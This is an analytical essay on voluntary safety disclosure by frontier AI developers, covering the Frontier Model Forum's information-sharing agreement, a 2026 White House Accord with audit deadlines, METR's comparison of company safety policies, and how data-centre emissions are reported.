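The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing the industry has to a trade association for safety. Its members in the account below are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes an agreement that they signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information:

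- flaws in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal models or tamper with them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't describe any.

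Under the agreement, companies talk to one another rather than to the public. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, by contrast, involved plant tours and advertising. The Forum could still protect a shared reputation by preventing accidents, and shared warnings might reduce the unilateralist's curse. But the agreement doesn't help outsiders compare members. The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from formal incident reports to a government authority. It warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. That concern is reasonable, but it means the frankest information is likely to stay private.

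In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, where industry consortia have been key to improving safety. They make five recommendations to consortia, including the Forum, and two to national regulators.

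Aviation and nuclear power are favorable comparisons, though, because their consortia succeeded. They show how a consortium can succeed, but not how often that happens. The chemical industry is a less encouraging precedent, since members of its Responsible Care program did not cut pollution faster than other firms.

The nuclear industry's body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also has powers that the Forum lacks. It inspects plants and gives operators report cards. Operators must be members to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses the inspections to set premiums. According to Trout, the Institute once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator, which can revoke licences. Trout thinks the Forum is very far from matching this. Thomas calls the Forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of self-regulatory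 organisation without legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

The Institute's success seems to depend more on what its members can find out about one another than on what the industry tells the public. It sends its report cards to operators. If AI developers copied this approach, they might become safer and protect their reputation without publishing any more than they do now.

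One advantage frontier AI companies have over chemical companies is their small number. Thomas expects a self-regulatory body for frontier AI to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with over 3,000 in the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Each company would bear a larger share of any damage to the industry than most chemical firms do, so free-riding should be less tempting.

Competition could outweigh this advantage. Thomas argues that a developer that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs to fund its next model. Even a developer that would suffer badly from an industry-wide disaster might accept a small risk of one to avoid almost certainly losing business this year.

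### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later reports). Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came up with the idea and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, helped gather support.

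The industry therefore largely wrote its own code, as the chemical association did in the 1980s. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended, a reason that fits legitimacy theory.

The one-page text calls for companies to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give their own staff enough power to oversee this. It also calls for outside audits and an independent board committee to review progress. It sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own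 oversight.

The Accord originally had no deadlines either. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* as follows.

| What each company should do | By the end of |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | December 2026 |
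| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members check its compliance | January 2027 |

A company could meet the audit deadline just by signing a contract, because the Accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. Only the plan for technical controls must be announced. The Accord is therefore better evidence that developers want to be seen acting together than that they are willing to disclose more.

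It improves on early Responsible Care, which relied on self-assessment, by including outside auditors from the start. How much this helps depends on who chooses the auditors and what they can see. Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and a new body to check the auditors' work.

The companies' public remarks also resemble an industry defending itself as a group. Huang described developers as "moving together as one". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, in the statement on the December meeting, officials and companies jointly repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. A firm that mainly wanted to protect itself after a rival's failure would be more likely to explain why it was safer than the rival. But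 executives at a joint event with the president have an obvious reason to sound united. A better test would be what each company published on its own website after the Hugging Face breach.

A wish to avoid regulation would explain the Accord at least as well as a shared reputation would. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that the companies signed it as calls for tighter guardrails were mounting. Duball describes it as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress remains deadlocked. If the companies did want to avoid regulation, the Accord could still backfire, since the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine.

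Microsoft and Amazon sent Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos to the lunch but did not sign. If the Accord reassures the public, both companies will benefit without having promised anything under it. That looks like free-riding, though both belong to the Forum and may have had other reasons for not signing.

### How much developers publish

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the industry's most distinctive disclosures, which are policies explaining how a company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

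METR checked each policy for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, security against theft, and conditions for halting development. Counting the elements in a policy gives a breadth score, much like the checklist scores that researchers give environmental reports.

| Company | Elements covered, out of 9 | Member of the Forum | Signed the Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9 | yes | yes |
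| Google | 9 | yes | yes |
| Meta | 9 | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | 9 | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | 9 | yes | no |
| Amazon | 8 | yes | no |
| G42 | 9 | no | no |
| Magic | 7 | no | no |
| xAI | 6 | no | yes |
| Naver | 5 | no | no |
| Nvidia | 5 | no | yes |
| Cohere | 4 | no | no |

The six members of the Forum cover 8.8 elements on average, and the other six cover 6.0. Membership may explain little of this gap. Most of the members are very large companies, and several are closer to the frontier than Cohere or Naver, so their models have more dangerous abilities to write about. METR also based its original 2024 list on features that a few early policies shared, so the companies that wrote those policies were bound to score well.

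The scores can't show whether AI developers voluntarily disclose more than other technology companies, because every company on the list develops AI. Researchers could make some of that comparison within companies. Meta, for instance, both runs social networks and builds AI models, so researchers could compare how much it publishes about the dangers of each while holding size, profits and management constant. They would still have to decide how much there was to report about each.

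The law also makes it harder to count this disclosure as voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable levels of risk. Legal duties can't explain the policies published in 2023 and 2024, but they may explain why companies maintain them now. Kierans and colleagues add that even voluntary standards can carry legal weight, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable rather than by what is common. A published policy could therefore help a developer defend itself in court, or help a plaintiff if the developer ignored it.

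AI also differs from older high-impact industries because a warning about its risks can advertise the product. An oil company doesn't make its oil more attractive by describing how badly a pipeline might leak. But a developer that warns that its model is good at finding security flaws also tells customers that the model is good at programming. Similarly, METR quotes OpenAI's finding that some models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats, which is a serious warning but also implies that the models know a lot of biology.

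The wish to attract customers could thus explain some of this disclosure, even if reputation played no part. If it does, developers should write more about dangers that come with useful abilities than about other dangers. The policies offer some evidence of this. Most cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia list manipulation among their main risks, and none of the twelve lists addiction or self-harm, which Brundage and colleagues think auditors should examine. However, these policies are meant for severe and often catastrophic risks, and companies may cover everyday harms in other documents. A biological attack could also kill far more people, which is a good reason to write about it first.

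Some developers may disclose because they are safer than their rivals and want credit for it, as voluntary disclosure theory predicts. Trout suggests that insurance can help developers prove the quality of their products to business customers. This seems to conflict with Thomas's claim that investing in safety loses customers, but they could both be right, because a bank will pay for an AI system that doesn't lose its data but has much less reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

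### Whether policies match conduct

Thomas gives two examples of developers lowering their standards under competitive pressure. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety tests before release. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. According to company emails, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

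OpenAI's policy covers all nine of METR's elements, so a broad policy doesn't guarantee careful conduct. But one company can't show that disclosure and conduct are unrelated across the industry. Developers with narrower policies might have behaved worse without their staff leaking emails about it.

Anthropic's decision is harder to interpret, because a company that openly withdraws a promise it no longer intends to keep brings its disclosure closer to its conduct. By that standard, Anthropic was more honest than a rival that kept a similar promise on its website and ignored it, even if the change made Anthropic's models less safe. All twelve policies provide for updates, so any developer can bring its policy into line with its conduct by weakening the policy. Researchers should therefore compare each policy with its earlier versions, as well as check whether the company complies with the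 latest one.

A proper test would also need a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the company's own publications. Researchers studying polluters can use data on toxic releases. To study AI developers, they would want to know how long each company tests its models, how well it protects them from theft and how often it overrules its safety staff, but most of this is confidential. If scrutiny deters firms from leaving out their worst figures, as Marquis and colleagues suggest, it can do so only where someone would notice the omission.

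The Accord's auditors could make such a test possible, but probably not soon. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An audit at the lowest level could still catch a company that had skipped its own tests, if the auditor may look at the records, but it would be less likely to catch one that had chosen easy tests.

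### Data centres

Data centres have an environmental impact in the ordinary sense, because they use a great deal of electricity and often water. This impact is much easier to trace than the harms that safety policies describe, since each site has an owner, an address and an electricity meter. The owner of an efficient data centre can publish figures that set it apart from its rivals, as voluntary disclosure theory would predict. Even so, opposition to one project might spread to others.

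Studies of company reports usually leave technology firms out of the high-impact group. As these firms build more data centres, they have more to report about energy. If researchers keep them in the comparison group, the disclosure gap between high-impact and other industries will seem to shrink, even if oil and chemical companies disclose as much as ever.

The Toxics Release Inventory wouldn't be much use for measuring frontier AI's environmental impact. Much of the pollution comes from the power stations that supply the electricity, so it's listed under their owners' names, and the inventory doesn't cover carbon dioxide. A developer that rents computing power can also leave the reporting to the data centre's owner, so someone who read only the developer's reports might conclude that it used hardly any energy.

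Even a company that reports its emissions can choose how to calculate those from its electricity. It can use the average for the local grid, or its own supply contracts, in which case renewable power counts as zero. Suppose a data centre uses a billion kilowatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide for each. The first method gives 400,000 tonnes. If contracts for wind and solar power cover 90% of its use, the second gives 40,000. Both figures can be accurate, but a company that publishes only the second appears to emit a tenth as much, even though power stations near the site may be burning as much gas as before. To compare AI developers with oil or chemical companies, researchers would need both figures for each site and the share of its electricity that goes to AI.
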